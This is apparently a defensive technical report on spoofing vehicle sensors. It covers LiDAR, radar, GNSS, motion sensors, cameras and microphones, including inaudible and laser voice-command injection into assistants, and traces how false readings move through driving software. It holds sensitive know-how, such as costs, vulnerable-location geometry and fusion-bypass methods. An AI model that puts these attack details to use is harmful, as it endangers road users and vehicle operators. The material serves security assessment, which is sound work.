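Finally, the team attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, at 5 km/h, it hit the car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The study did not attack a self-driving vehicle at high speed. A high-speed crash is a reasonable inference, because the 60 km/h trials show that the attack can blind a LiDAR's detector at that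 speed, and the slow trials show that a blinded vehicle can crash. The road trials tested detection from LiDAR alone, so a camera might also have seen the pedestrian.

The attacking device cost about $2,300, plus roughly $10,000 for laboratory equipment that an attacker could partly replace with cheaper parts. Sato and colleagues say in their conference slides that building it takes a lot of engineering work. A determined, skilled group could therefore carry out this attack on the delivery company's robots, but someone who just wants to annoy a robot probably couldn't. The researchers informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies before publication, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

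### Shifting the vehicle's estimated position

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is. The software applies a movement T to each scan to line it up with a map or with earlier scans. It calculates the remaining mismatch e(Tp_i) for each point p_i and adjusts T until the total mismatch is as small as possible.

This search is fragile in some surroundings. Beside a long, smooth wall, the scan fits almost equally well if the vehicle is two metres farther along, and only a feature such as a doorway or lamp post distinguishes the two positions. An attacker who removes those few points from the scan, or adds a false structure that outweighs them, can make the estimated position drift along the wall.

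*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find vulnerable places. The method calculates a matrix H = ΣJ_iᵀJ_i, where J_i describes how the mismatch at point i changes as the vehicle moves. The eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the scan fixes the position least firmly. The method then scores each point by how much it helps fix the position in that direction. An attacker with one laser can tamper with an arc of about 80 degrees, so a place is vulnerable if the high-scoring points lie together within such an arc, which tends to happen in open areas. Between buildings, useful points lie all around the vehicle, and the untouched ones are usually enough to keep the estimate correct.

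In simulation, removal attacks from a calculated location caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from random locations. The team then attacked a ground vehicle carrying a VLP-32c LiDAR and ran three common positioning programs on the data. Removing points caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres. Adding points caused smaller errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres, because the spoofing equipment could reach only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. Even the smallest error is several times the 0.29 metres that the team calculates would make a vehicle touch a lane line on local roads.

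Two choices made these errors easier to produce. The team limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, removing distant landmarks, so that some parts of the course would be more vulnerable. They also assumed the vehicle used LiDAR alone, with no motion sensors or satellite positioning. Nagata and colleagues suggested that motion sensors might help, and that operators could use the same score to find weak spots on their own routes. The delivery company could do this cheaply if its vehicles already record scans, and could then rely more on other sensors at those spots.

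*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a successor to that work, undermines part of that advice because its attack targets places with plenty of buildings and other features. The earlier attack injected a curved wall, whose points pulled the position estimate in many directions and partly cancelled out. The new attack injects a flat wall or a corner, so that the false points pull mostly the same way, and moves it towards or away from the vehicle. The movement between scans has to be small, because positioning software discards pairs of points that are too far apart, but each scan adds a little more error.

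In simulations at 100 attack locations on each of three courses, the moving wall caused an error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. In an indoor test with real equipment, the error reached three metres in nearly 100% of runs with each of three positioning programs, including two that combine LiDAR with a motion sensor. Adding motion data is evidently not enough to prevent these errors. In simulation, a separate check that compared the LiDAR-based estimate with one from motion sensors alone caught 97% of the attack-induced errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

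The indoor figure comes from running the programs 100 times with different random settings on each recording, so it reflects how reliably the software fails more than how reliably an attacker could repeat the attack. The LiDAR was again a VLP-16, whose scan order is predictable, and Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective on newer LiDARs. For now, the strongest attack on positioning in built-up areas mainly threatens vehicles with older sensors, while the removal attack in open areas also threatens vehicles with some newer sensors.

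### Electromagnetic interference

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference to disturb the circuits inside a LiDAR, which means a false signal doesn't have to enter through the lens. The paper identified three places where the interference gets in: the circuit that receives the returning light, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition, and the parts that steer the beam. In tests on five commercial LiDARs, the attacks disrupted measured points, added false ones, removed real ones and shut a LiDAR down completely.

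An optical filter does not stop a disturbance that begins in the wiring behind it. Ordinary electromagnetic compatibility testing does not guarantee protection either, since these effects occurred even though such devices are strictly tested. Of the four effects, a shutdown is the easiest for the vehicle to detect, if its software treats missing LiDAR data as a fault and not as an empty road.

### Mirrors

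An attacker can fool a LiDAR with a mirror, without any electronics. When a pulse hits the mirror, it bounces off, strikes another object, and may come back the same way. The LiDAR measures the travel time correctly but calculates the position as if the light had gone straight out and back. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the other object is 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a point 9 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object behind it by deflecting pulses to the side.

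In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with mirrors that cost about $60. With the vehicle standing still, a mirror in front of a traffic cone made the cone disappear from the point cloud at every angle they tried. Reflections from a few mirror tiles produced a false object. Autoware's detector labelled it "unknown" with two tiles, but classified it as a car with about 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. A self-driving test car stopped for the false object at 8 km/h. The rear-end collisions the team describes happened only in a simulator.

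Unpredictable pulses don't help against mirrors, because the returning light is the LiDAR's own and carries the right timing and fingerprint. But the attacker has to leave a mirror in place, where a camera or a passer-by could notice it. A mirror used to hide a cone also becomes an obstacle that the vehicle may hit. Creating a false car is probably more useful to an attacker, since the mirror can stand at the roadside.

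### How attackers deceive radar

Car radar uses radio waves about four millimetres long. Most car radars measure distance by sending a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily, rather than by timing separate pulses. The radar compares each echo's frequency with the one it is sending when the echo arrives. The echo left earlier, so its frequency is lower, and the gap grows with distance. If the frequency rises at rate S, an echo from distance d has a gap of f = 2Sd/c, where c is the speed of light, so d = cf/(2S).

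Suppose the radar's frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond. The echo from an object 50 metres away arrives after about 333 nanoseconds, when the gap between the transmitted and received frequencies is 10 megahertz. If an attacker sends a copy of that echo 100 nanoseconds later, the gap becomes 13 megahertz and the radar reports an object at 65 metres. The same delay to a LiDAR pulse would also cause a 15-metre error.

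As with LiDAR, an attacker who only repeats the signal they receive can make an object seem farther away than their own position, but not closer. To make it seem closer, they have to generate a matching chirp and start it early. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 attack in which Miura and colleagues falsified the distance with a low-cost replica of the radar. Attackers rarely lack the power to do this, because a real echo travels out and back and weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the attacker's signal travels one way and weakens only with the square.

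However, several features of radar make it difficult to fake a convincing object. The receiver keeps only a limited range of frequency gaps. If that range is 15 megahertz in the example above, the attacker's chirp has to start within about half a microsecond of the radar's own. If the two chirps rise at different rates, the gap changes while the radar is measuring it. The false echo then spreads across many distances and looks like noise, so the attack jams the radar instead of spoofing it.

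The false object also needs a believable speed. Radar measures speed from small shifts in the wave between one chirp and the next, and a movement of only two millimetres shifts the wave by a full cycle. An attacker who gets the distance right but not these shifts may produce a car that seems to approach at 70 km/h while staying in the same place. Radar also finds an object's direction by comparing the signal's arrival at several antennas, so a false echo normally appears in the direction of the transmitter. With the VLP-16 laser sensor, by contrast, one device spread false points over 80 degrees.

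Hiding an object from radar is harder still. Radar can register several echoes from one direction at different distances, so a false echo usually appears alongside the real one without replacing it. The attacker would have to cover the real echo with noise, which the radar can detect, or change the object itself, as RAND did with its metal reflectors. These limits make it worth comparing radar readings with LiDAR readings, but an attacker with precise equipment can overcome some of them, so radar readings are not proof.

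### What to ask the sensor's maker

Published tests cover only some products. The nine-sensor study, for example, did not include Waymo's own LiDARs or those with longer infrared wavelengths. A buyer usually has to ask the maker directly:

1. Does the sensor vary the timing of its pulses or chirps, and by how much? In the nine-sensor study, the variation in one LiDAR scattered false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and in another by 110 metres. Both makers could truthfully say that their product randomises its timing.
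2. If the sensor marks its pulses, how closely must a returning pulse match? A generous tolerance makes guessing easier. Sato and colleagues found that the older removal attack was enough to defeat the fingerprint on the Livox Mid-360.
3. Which wavelengths reach the detector, and is there a filter for the rest?
4. What does the sensor do when two pulses arrive in one listening period? A sensor that reports only the stronger one throws away evidence of an attack.
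5. Does it discard points at very short range, and does it tell the vehicle when it has done so?
6. How does it report that it has lost part of its view? The vehicle needs to distinguish "nothing there" from "no reliable measurement" so that it can slow down.
7. Did anyone test it with deliberate electromagnetic interference, aimed at the receiver, the monitoring sensors and the beam steering separately?
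8. For a radar, does it reject objects whose measured speed does not match their change in distance?
9. Who ran the spoofing tests, on which hardware and software version, and did the testers know how the defence worked? Ask for results on a moving vehicle, and for the detection rate at each distance without an attack, since a success rate means little without it.

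## Checking satellite positioning, motion sensors, cameras and microphones

A LiDAR or radar times the return of its own signal, but a GNSS receiver transmits nothing and calculates its position from signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. The format of the civilian signals is public.

### How a receiver calculates position and time

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts its own position and the time at which its signal left. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. But the receiver's own clock is much cheaper, and it is wrong by some unknown amount, b. The distance it measures to satellite i is therefore

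ρ_i = |x − s_i| + cb

where x is the receiver's position and s_i is the satellite's. The position has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving the equations gives it the correct time as well as its position, which is why a spoofed receiver can also show the wrong date.

A one-dimensional example shows how a timing error becomes a distance error. Suppose transmitters A and B stand at the two ends of a straight road 30 kilometres long, and a vehicle is 10 kilometres from A. The signals take 33.3 and 66.7 microseconds to reach it. If L is the length of the road and t_A and t_B are the measured delays, the vehicle's distance from A is

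x = (L + c(t_A − t_B)) / 2

which comes to 10 kilometres. The vehicle's clock error cancels out because it affects both delays equally. If an attacker makes the signal from A appear one microsecond late, the answer becomes 10.15 kilometres, so the vehicle seems to be 150 metres farther along the road. If both signals appear one microsecond late, the position stays correct and only the clock is wrong.

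Delaying satellite signals by unequal amounts changes the position a receiver calculates, while delaying them all equally changes only the time. An attacker who records the signals in one place and rebroadcasts them in another adds the same delay to all of them, so the receiver calculates the position where they were recorded and sets its clock slightly behind. Very small timing errors matter to a vehicle on a road, because a false shift of 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, corresponds to only 12 nanoseconds.

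### Sudden jumps and gradual takeovers

Military satellite signals use secret codes. Most civilian ones still lack authentication, although Europe's Galileo system has started to sign its messages. An attacker can therefore generate signals for any position by changing either the apparent distances to the satellites or the messages.

Equipment for faking satellite signals has become much cheaper. According to Xu and colleagues, a complete laboratory simulator costs between $20,000 and $50,000, but researchers have attacked a car's navigation with a pen-sized radio transmitter that cost $223 and worked from 40 metres away.

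The crude way to spoof satellite positioning is to overpower the real signals, which are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so that the receiver loses them and locks on to the false ones. This usually makes the reported position or time jump, which a simple validation check can catch.

A gradual takeover avoids the jump. A receiver tracks each satellite by generating a copy of that satellite's code and continually shifting it to match the incoming signal. The attacker's signal starts in line with the real one, becomes stronger, and then slowly moves away, and the receiver follows it. If the false position drifts by one metre per second, it will be wrong by 120 metres after two minutes, and no single reading would look impossible. This is much harder to do, because the attacker has to know where the target's antenna is and how it is moving. One element of the basic GPS code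 lasts about a microsecond, in which the signal travels about 300 metres, and the false signal has to start well within that distance of the real one.

In *All Your GPS Are Belong to Us* (2018), Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested a slow GPS spoofing attack on drivers. Their software looked for a false route whose turns matched the real roads, so that the spoken directions would make sense while leading the driver somewhere else. In a driving simulator, 95% of the 40 participants followed the directions to the wrong destination without recognising the attack, even though they could see the street. A self-driving vehicle that compares its surroundings with a detailed map might detect the mismatch sooner, but one that relies mainly on satellite positioning has less information than those drivers had. A false position can also trigger a vehicle's own safety rules. Xu and colleagues describe attacks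 that make a drone land by feeding it a false position inside a no-fly zone.

### Spoofing of ships and aircraft

The best-known early count comes from *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a report by the American non-profit research group C4ADS. It identified 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing in Russia, Crimea and Syria from February 2016 onwards. They occurred at 10 locations and affected the navigation systems of 1,311 civilian vessels.

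Since then the problem has spread to airlines. Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, an article from early 2026, explains that most of the false signals are meant for military aircraft and drones in war zones, but airliners also pick them up because the powerful transmitters cover large areas. The OpsGroup's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), by pilots, controllers and engineers, put the number of spoofed flights at about 1,500 a day, up from 300 earlier that year.

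More recent figures also show growth, but many of them combine spoofing with jamming. IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, is one of the few to separate the two. Reported spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, while reported jamming rose by 67%. Some of the rise in spoofing reports could come from crews getting better at recognising it. Data recorded by the aircraft don't depend on crews' recognition, and they also show an increase. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) gives IATA's estimate of 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 31 in 2022. However, a loss of GPS is more typical of jamming than of spoofing.

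Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's aviation agency that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights around the Baltic in the first four months of 2025. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) also reports that more than 27% of the region's flights had interference in April. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cited reports of more than 700 flights with suspected spoofing in the Gulf by March 2026.

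The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, regularly lists airspace affected by jamming or spoofing. For the week to 25 November 2026, EASA (2026) listed 43 flight information regions (the blocks of airspace that one authority manages) and marked six of them for spoofing. For the previous 30 days, it listed 49 and marked ten. EASA's software looks for groups of aircraft that report poor position quality, which suggests jamming, and for pairs of positions that would require a physically impossible speed, which suggests spoofing. The second test would miss spoofing that shifts an aircraft's reported position gradually, so spoofing may also occur in regions that EASA hasn't marked for it.

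At sea, the recent figures are mostly about jamming. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026. That August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that takes reports from merchant ships, said that reports of GNSS interference there were below their March peak and that missiles and drones were the greater danger. Drones are also a main target, but public counts for them are scarce because armies have little reason to publish how many they have diverted or lost.

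All of these figures describe effects on navigation equipment, not AI failures. The symptoms that EASA lists for spoofed aircraft, which include wrong positions, shifted clocks and false terrain warnings, arise in conventional software that takes its position from the receiver. Some of the drones may well use AI to steer or find targets, but a false position would mislead a drone with or without it. The figures are still relevant to the delivery vehicle because its receiver uses the same civilian signals. They show that its owner should expect interference aimed at others to affect the vehicle more often than interference aimed at it.

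Spoofed positions can also end up in an AI system's training data. Ships and aircraft automatically broadcast the position that their receivers calculate, and organisations collect these broadcasts. UKMTO's map of traffic through Hormuz combines more than 100,000 of them. Anyone who used such records to train a model to predict ship movements or detect smuggling would be including spoofed positions unless they removed them first.

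### What a vehicle's owner can learn from aviation

Pilots can see when jamming has cut off GPS, but during spoofing they "may not see anything different", a manager at Honeywell, which sells protective equipment, told Aviation Week. A delivery vehicle therefore shouldn't rely on a GPS receiver just because it is working. Many receivers already compare measurements from different satellites, but false signals can pass that test if they are consistent with each other.

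The effects of spoofing can also outlast the false signal. EASA asks airlines to report receivers that fail to recover within a reasonable time after the aircraft leaves the affected area. Aviation Week cites a bulletin about aircraft that reach the North Atlantic with navigation systems still impaired by spoofing earlier in the flight. A test of the delivery vehicle should continue after the signal stops and check the clock as well as the position.

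*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes software on Boeing aircraft that logs which symptoms of satellite navigation interference an aircraft experienced and where. A delivery company could log the same information across its fleet. If five vehicles lose their position at the same junction, the cause is probably outside the vehicles.

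### False motion readings

Between satellite readings, a vehicle can estimate its movement with accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A small, cheap accelerometer is a tiny weight on springs etched into a chip. When the vehicle accelerates, the weight lags behind and the chip measures by how much. A gyroscope of this kind keeps a weight vibrating and measures the sideways push on it when the chip turns.

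Sound can move these weights too. Like a child's swing, each one has a natural frequency at which small, repeated pushes build up into a large movement. A sound at that frequency shakes the weight even when the vehicle is still.

The chip measures the weight's position only at intervals, so rapid shaking may not average out to zero as it should. If the chip takes 1,000 readings a second and the weight vibrates exactly 5,000 times a second, every reading falls at the same point in the weight's swing. The readings then look like a steady acceleration, much as a spinning wheel can look motionless on film. A filter in front of the measuring circuit should remove vibrations this fast, but in some chips the filter lets them through, or the amplifier in front of the filter distorts them.

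*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) measured how common this weakness was by playing sound at 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. The researchers could push the readings away from their true values in 75% of the models and control the readings in 65%. They also made a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken, using a five-dollar speaker, and steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone whose motion sensor controlled the car.

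Gyroscopes have the same problem, with more serious results for drones. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models and found that seven responded strongly to sound. They then attacked two flying drones, one of which lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

The speaker that caused the crashes was mounted on the drone, about ten centimetres from the sensor. In open air, the power of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker ten metres away would need about 10,000 times the power to have the same effect. A sound that strong is hard to hide if people can hear it, and Xu and colleagues classify attacks on motion sensors as noticeable to the vehicle's user. The frequency that disrupts the sensor also differs between models, so an attacker has to know which chip the vehicle contains.

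The sensor's mounting also affects how much sound reaches it. A chip inside a sealed housing, with foam or rubber around it, receives much less sound than one on an exposed circuit board. Manufacturers often add soft mounts to protect the sensor from engine vibration, but a mount that absorbs slow vibrations doesn't necessarily absorb fast ones. The owner should therefore ask for a test with sound.

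Radio interference can corrupt a motion sensor's data without moving the weight inside it, because the wires between the sensor and the computer can act as antennas. *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by making drones fall with interference that corrupted the sensor data on their way to the flight controller. Metal shielding, short wires and error checks on each message protect against this, but soft mounts don't. Distance also helps because the interference weakens as it spreads.

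Newer work suggests that the danger depends heavily on the type of vehicle. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, notes that a drone needs motion readings to stay level, and that one common flight controller makes the necessary corrections 400 times a second. A four-wheeled delivery vehicle stays upright without these readings and can check them against its wheel rotation. But motion sensors also help check LiDAR positioning, and that check is of little use if the attacker can falsify both.

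Some cameras use motion sensors to counteract shaking. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that uses sound to make the sensor register false movement. The camera's correction then blurs the picture, which causes an AI model to misidentify objects.

### False images

A camera measures the light that comes through its lens, and an attacker can add light in three main ways.

An attacker can project a picture onto the road or show it on a screen. As with a sticker on a road sign, the camera records the scene correctly, but the vehicle's model mistakes a flat picture for a solid object. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested this on two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. They inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, so briefly that a person could easily miss it. The Tesla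 stopped in the middle of the road, and the Mobileye showed its driver a false notification. A vehicle with LiDAR could detect that a projected obstacle has no depth, but a fake sign on a real billboard is harder to rule out this way, and a map of known signs would help more.

Many cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, which people cannot see, but others omit the filter to capture better images at night. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, shone infrared lasers at traffic signs and recorded the results with four cameras sensitive to infrared. The reflections caused sign-reading models to misclassify the signs in up to 100% of indoor tests with a stationary camera, and in at least 80.5% of outdoor tests from a moving vehicle. A check for the physical traits of laser reflections detected 96% of the attacks. An owner can start by finding out whether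 the camera has an infrared filter.

The remaining method shines a laser straight into the lens. It exploits the rolling shutter in most cheap image sensors, which records a picture one row at a time. A laser that flashes while the sensor is recording certain rows adds a coloured stripe to those rows and leaves the rest of the picture intact. This is sensor spoofing in the strict sense, because nothing in the scene has that colour.

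In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan, Xu and colleagues used such stripes to change the apparent colour of traffic lights. They tested two recognition systems and five cameras. At best, they made the software read green as red in 86.25% of attempts, and red as green in 30%. Reading red as green is the more dangerous error, and it is unacceptable for a vehicle to run even a few red lights. The attack worked over consecutive frames on a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away. A sensor that exposes all its rows at once would not produce stripes, although a strong enough laser could still blind it.

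These experiments all date from before 2025. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), a study of commercial vehicles that used altered and fake signs rather than light, gives some reason to doubt that laboratory success rates carry over to the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that a published attack could succeed every time against a particular function of a particular system, but that overall success rates were much lower than earlier work had led people to expect. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to hide it during the entire approach. This helps less against fake signs, since the system may keep a fake sign in memory just as well as a real one.

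### False voice commands

A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage. Ideally the voltage would be exactly proportional to the pressure, but real microphones are slightly non-linear. If s is the incoming sound, the output is roughly

output = as + bs²

where b is small. The squared term makes it possible to hide speech in ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. The attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with a recorded voice, m(t), so that the sound in the air is s = (1 + m(t))cos(ωt). Squaring this produces a term ½(1 + m(t))², which contains the voice at its ordinary pitch, along with other tones too high to matter. The microphone's filter removes the ultrasound and keeps the voice. People nearby hear nothing, but the speech recognition software receives a spoken command.

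In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried this on several voice assistants, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched another phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation settings of an Audi. The attacks worked from at most 1.75 metres, partly because ultrasound weakens quickly in air. This short range is a serious limit outdoors but matters much less in a lift or a parked car.

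Attacks that use light can work from much farther away. Many modern microphones are small chips, and a laser of varying brightness shone through the chip's opening makes it produce a voltage as if it had picked up sound. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues described the effect in *Light Commands* (2020). They aimed lasers at devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, and took control of some from up to 110 metres away and one through a window from another building. Many of the devices did not check who was speaking, so the researchers could open garage doors and unlock cars connected to the owners' accounts.

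Later work has extended both of these older experiments. *LaserAdv* (2024) used a laser to add a disturbance to a real person's speech instead of injecting a complete command. A single disturbance made three speech recognition systems mistake other commands for the attacker's chosen one, with success rates of up to 100% for DeepSpeech, 92% for OpenAI's Whisper and 88% for iFlytek. The attack worked from up to 120 metres away. It depends on the AI model as well as the microphone, because the researchers had to find a disturbance that the models would misinterpret.

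A laser attack needs a clear line of sight to the microphone's opening, so a cheap cover that lets sound through but blocks light is a useful defence. Comparing several microphones also helps, since a real voice reaches all of them while a narrow beam may hit only one. Ultrasound can also reach all of them, so the manufacturer has to filter it out before it gets to the non-linear part of the circuit.

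The simplest protection for the delivery vehicle is to limit what voice commands can do. Xu and colleagues list a false voice command as one way to send a vehicle to the wrong destination. If the microphone is only there for customers to ask for help, there is no reason to let a spoken command change the route or open the parcel compartment. Similarly, a language model that takes spoken requests should ask for a PIN or a tap on a screen before it spends money or unlocks anything.

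## Tracing whether a false reading changes what the machine does

A false reading endangers people only if it changes how the vehicle moves, and several pieces of software process the reading before it can affect the steering or brakes. In a conventional self-driving system such as Apollo, detection software reports the objects in each frame (one camera picture or one LiDAR scan), and tracking software links these reports over time to work out each object's speed. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning software uses that forecast to choose a path and speed, which control software carries out.

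Any of these steps can remove an error or make it worse. A tracker may ignore an object that appears in only one frame, while a small error in an object's speed can make its predicted position off by several metres. Errors in the vehicle's own position start elsewhere but can affect most of the same steps, because the software uses that position to place other objects on the map.

### The error propagation graph

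Zhang, Luo and colleagues organised their survey of 121 papers around a diagram that they call a system error propagation graph. It has nodes for the physical attack, for errors in each part of the system, and for physical consequences such as a collision. Arrows join the nodes, and each arrow carries a condition that must hold for the error to continue. The graph describes each error mainly by four attributes:

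| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | One frame | Several frames, with gaps | Every frame |
| Intensity | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Much larger than ordinary faults |
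| Distance from the vehicle | Close enough to need an immediate response | Will matter soon | Too far away to matter directly |

Two yes-or-no entries record whether the target vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

An error normally keeps its attributes as it passes from one node to the next, but some steps change them. If an attack works in fewer than 90% of frames, the error's continuity is at most at the middle level. Tracking can raise it to the highest level by filling the gaps between those frames. Prediction can turn an error at a middle distance into a close one, and only a close error can cause hard braking or a collision.

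Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences. Fifteen specialists later checked graphs of attacks they knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The method is therefore good for finding steps missing from an attack paper, but it cannot give the probability of a crash.

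### A false vehicle ahead

The survey's worked example is an attacker who uses a laser to create a false vehicle in front of a self-driving car. In the most direct case, the LiDAR detector reports a vehicle a few metres ahead and the planner brakes hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this attack difficult against modern sensors, especially when the false object is less than five metres away, because the attacker has to imitate the dense set of points that a real car returns at that range.

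The other path starts with a phantom that is farther away and appears to move. The tracker estimates its speed, the prediction software projects where it will go, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. If the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and a phantom 40 metres ahead seems to approach at the same speed, the software would predict a collision in two seconds. If the phantom stood still, the vehicle would have four seconds and could slow down more gently.

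Existing equipment may not be able to produce the moving phantom this path needs, although the survey says it can. The survey also finds that attacks through tracking and prediction require high precision and continuity. Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs and could make a chosen shape appear only in data from the oldest. The path is therefore most plausible for vehicles with older sensors.

The result also depends on details of the driving software. Earlier researchers attacked a prediction neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo bases its predictions mostly on the lanes. It also smooths each object's recorded path and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. A researcher who connects a detector directly to a prediction network would miss these safeguards, so the delivery company needs to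 trace errors through the software it actually runs.

Some errors matter only in particular scenes. A missed stop sign is most dangerous when another vehicle is crossing, and a delay in detecting a car matters more when the gap between the two vehicles is shrinking quickly. An attacker has to find or create the right scene as well as fool the sensor.

Attackers also rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors and software. The survey mentions an attack that calculates false satellite positions from the victim's own LiDAR data, which an attacker at the roadside is unlikely to have.

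### From one frame to several

An attack that creates a false detection in most frames may still fail to sustain it. If the attacker succeeds in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of succeeding in n frames in a row is pⁿ. The right-hand column below shows how much easier the attack becomes if the tracker tolerates two gaps in ten frames. These figures are calculated, not measured in tests.

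| Chance of success per frame | All 10 frames | At least 8 of 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A spoofing attack can mislead a vehicle's tracker without succeeding in every frame. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated ten groups of false points over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and registered a nonexistent car on a collision course, about one second from impact. This was a single sequence, so it doesn't show that the attack generally works in 80% of frames.

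As with RAND's printed patterns, real frames are not independent, so successes and failures tend to come in runs. If each frame has an 80% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row could range from 11%, if the frames are independent, to 80%, if they all succeed or fail together. A tester should therefore report the longest unbroken run of successes as well as the average success rate.

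An attack must succeed in many consecutive frames to hide a real object from the tracker, but briefly changing the object's label may be an easier way to disrupt tracking. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The researchers changed the label digitally, so the experiment shows what the error would do but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

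### How sensor fusion suppresses errors

Fusion software can combine sensor data at different stages. In one design, a camera model first finds a car in the image, and LiDAR software then looks in that direction for the car's three-dimensional position. False LiDAR points over an empty stretch of road have little effect, because the LiDAR software doesn't search where the camera model found nothing. In another design, a neural network merges partly processed data from both sensors. A third design detects objects separately in each sensor's data and combines the results during tracking.

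Hallyburton and colleagues tested four fusion models against false vehicles placed without regard to the camera image. On three of the models, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion can therefore protect against simple spoofing if the model is otherwise accurate.

The effect of a false reading also depends on how the delivery vehicle handles disagreement between its two sensors. If it reacts only when both report an object, an attacker has to fool both to create a phantom object but only one to hide a real car. If it reacts when either reports an object, the reverse is true. An owner therefore needs separate test results for false objects and missed ones.

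Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues had been tested against sensor fusion. An attack that often succeeds against LiDAR alone may not work on a vehicle that also uses cameras, but the lack of tests does not show that fusion would have stopped it.

### The frustum attack

A single camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. A box drawn around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid of space that has its tip at the camera and extends past the car. With the tip cut off, this shape is a frustum. False LiDAR points anywhere inside the frustum line up with the real car in the image, even if they are many metres nearer or farther away.

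Hallyburton and colleagues used this ambiguity to attack fusion by spoofing only the LiDAR. The attacker needs to know roughly where a real car is, but nothing about the detection model. In one simulated example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. Twenty false points placed seven metres behind it made the software report the car there instead of at its real position.

The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on recorded street scenes, using four fusion models and three LiDAR-only models. For nearly every car between 15 and 60 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points created a false detection nearby, although one model resisted somewhat better beyond 40 metres. An attacker on the road would have to choose a combination without trying them all, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Making the real car disappear was harder. At 35 metres,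 it was possible for about half the cars on all but one model.

A random cluster of false points worked about as well as one shaped like a car, which makes the attack easier. However, the simulated clusters varied in distance by only about ten centimetres. The timing variation in newer LiDARs can scatter false points by 1.5 metres or more, so the result may not apply to them.

Simulated sequences also affected tracking and driving decisions. In a motorway scene, five false readings over one second made the tracker register the car ahead as speeding away, although its speed had not changed. Adaptive cruise control would respond by accelerating towards it. In another test, the team added the false points to data captured from a driving simulator and ran Apollo on the result. Apollo detected a nearby object and braked to a stop in its lane.

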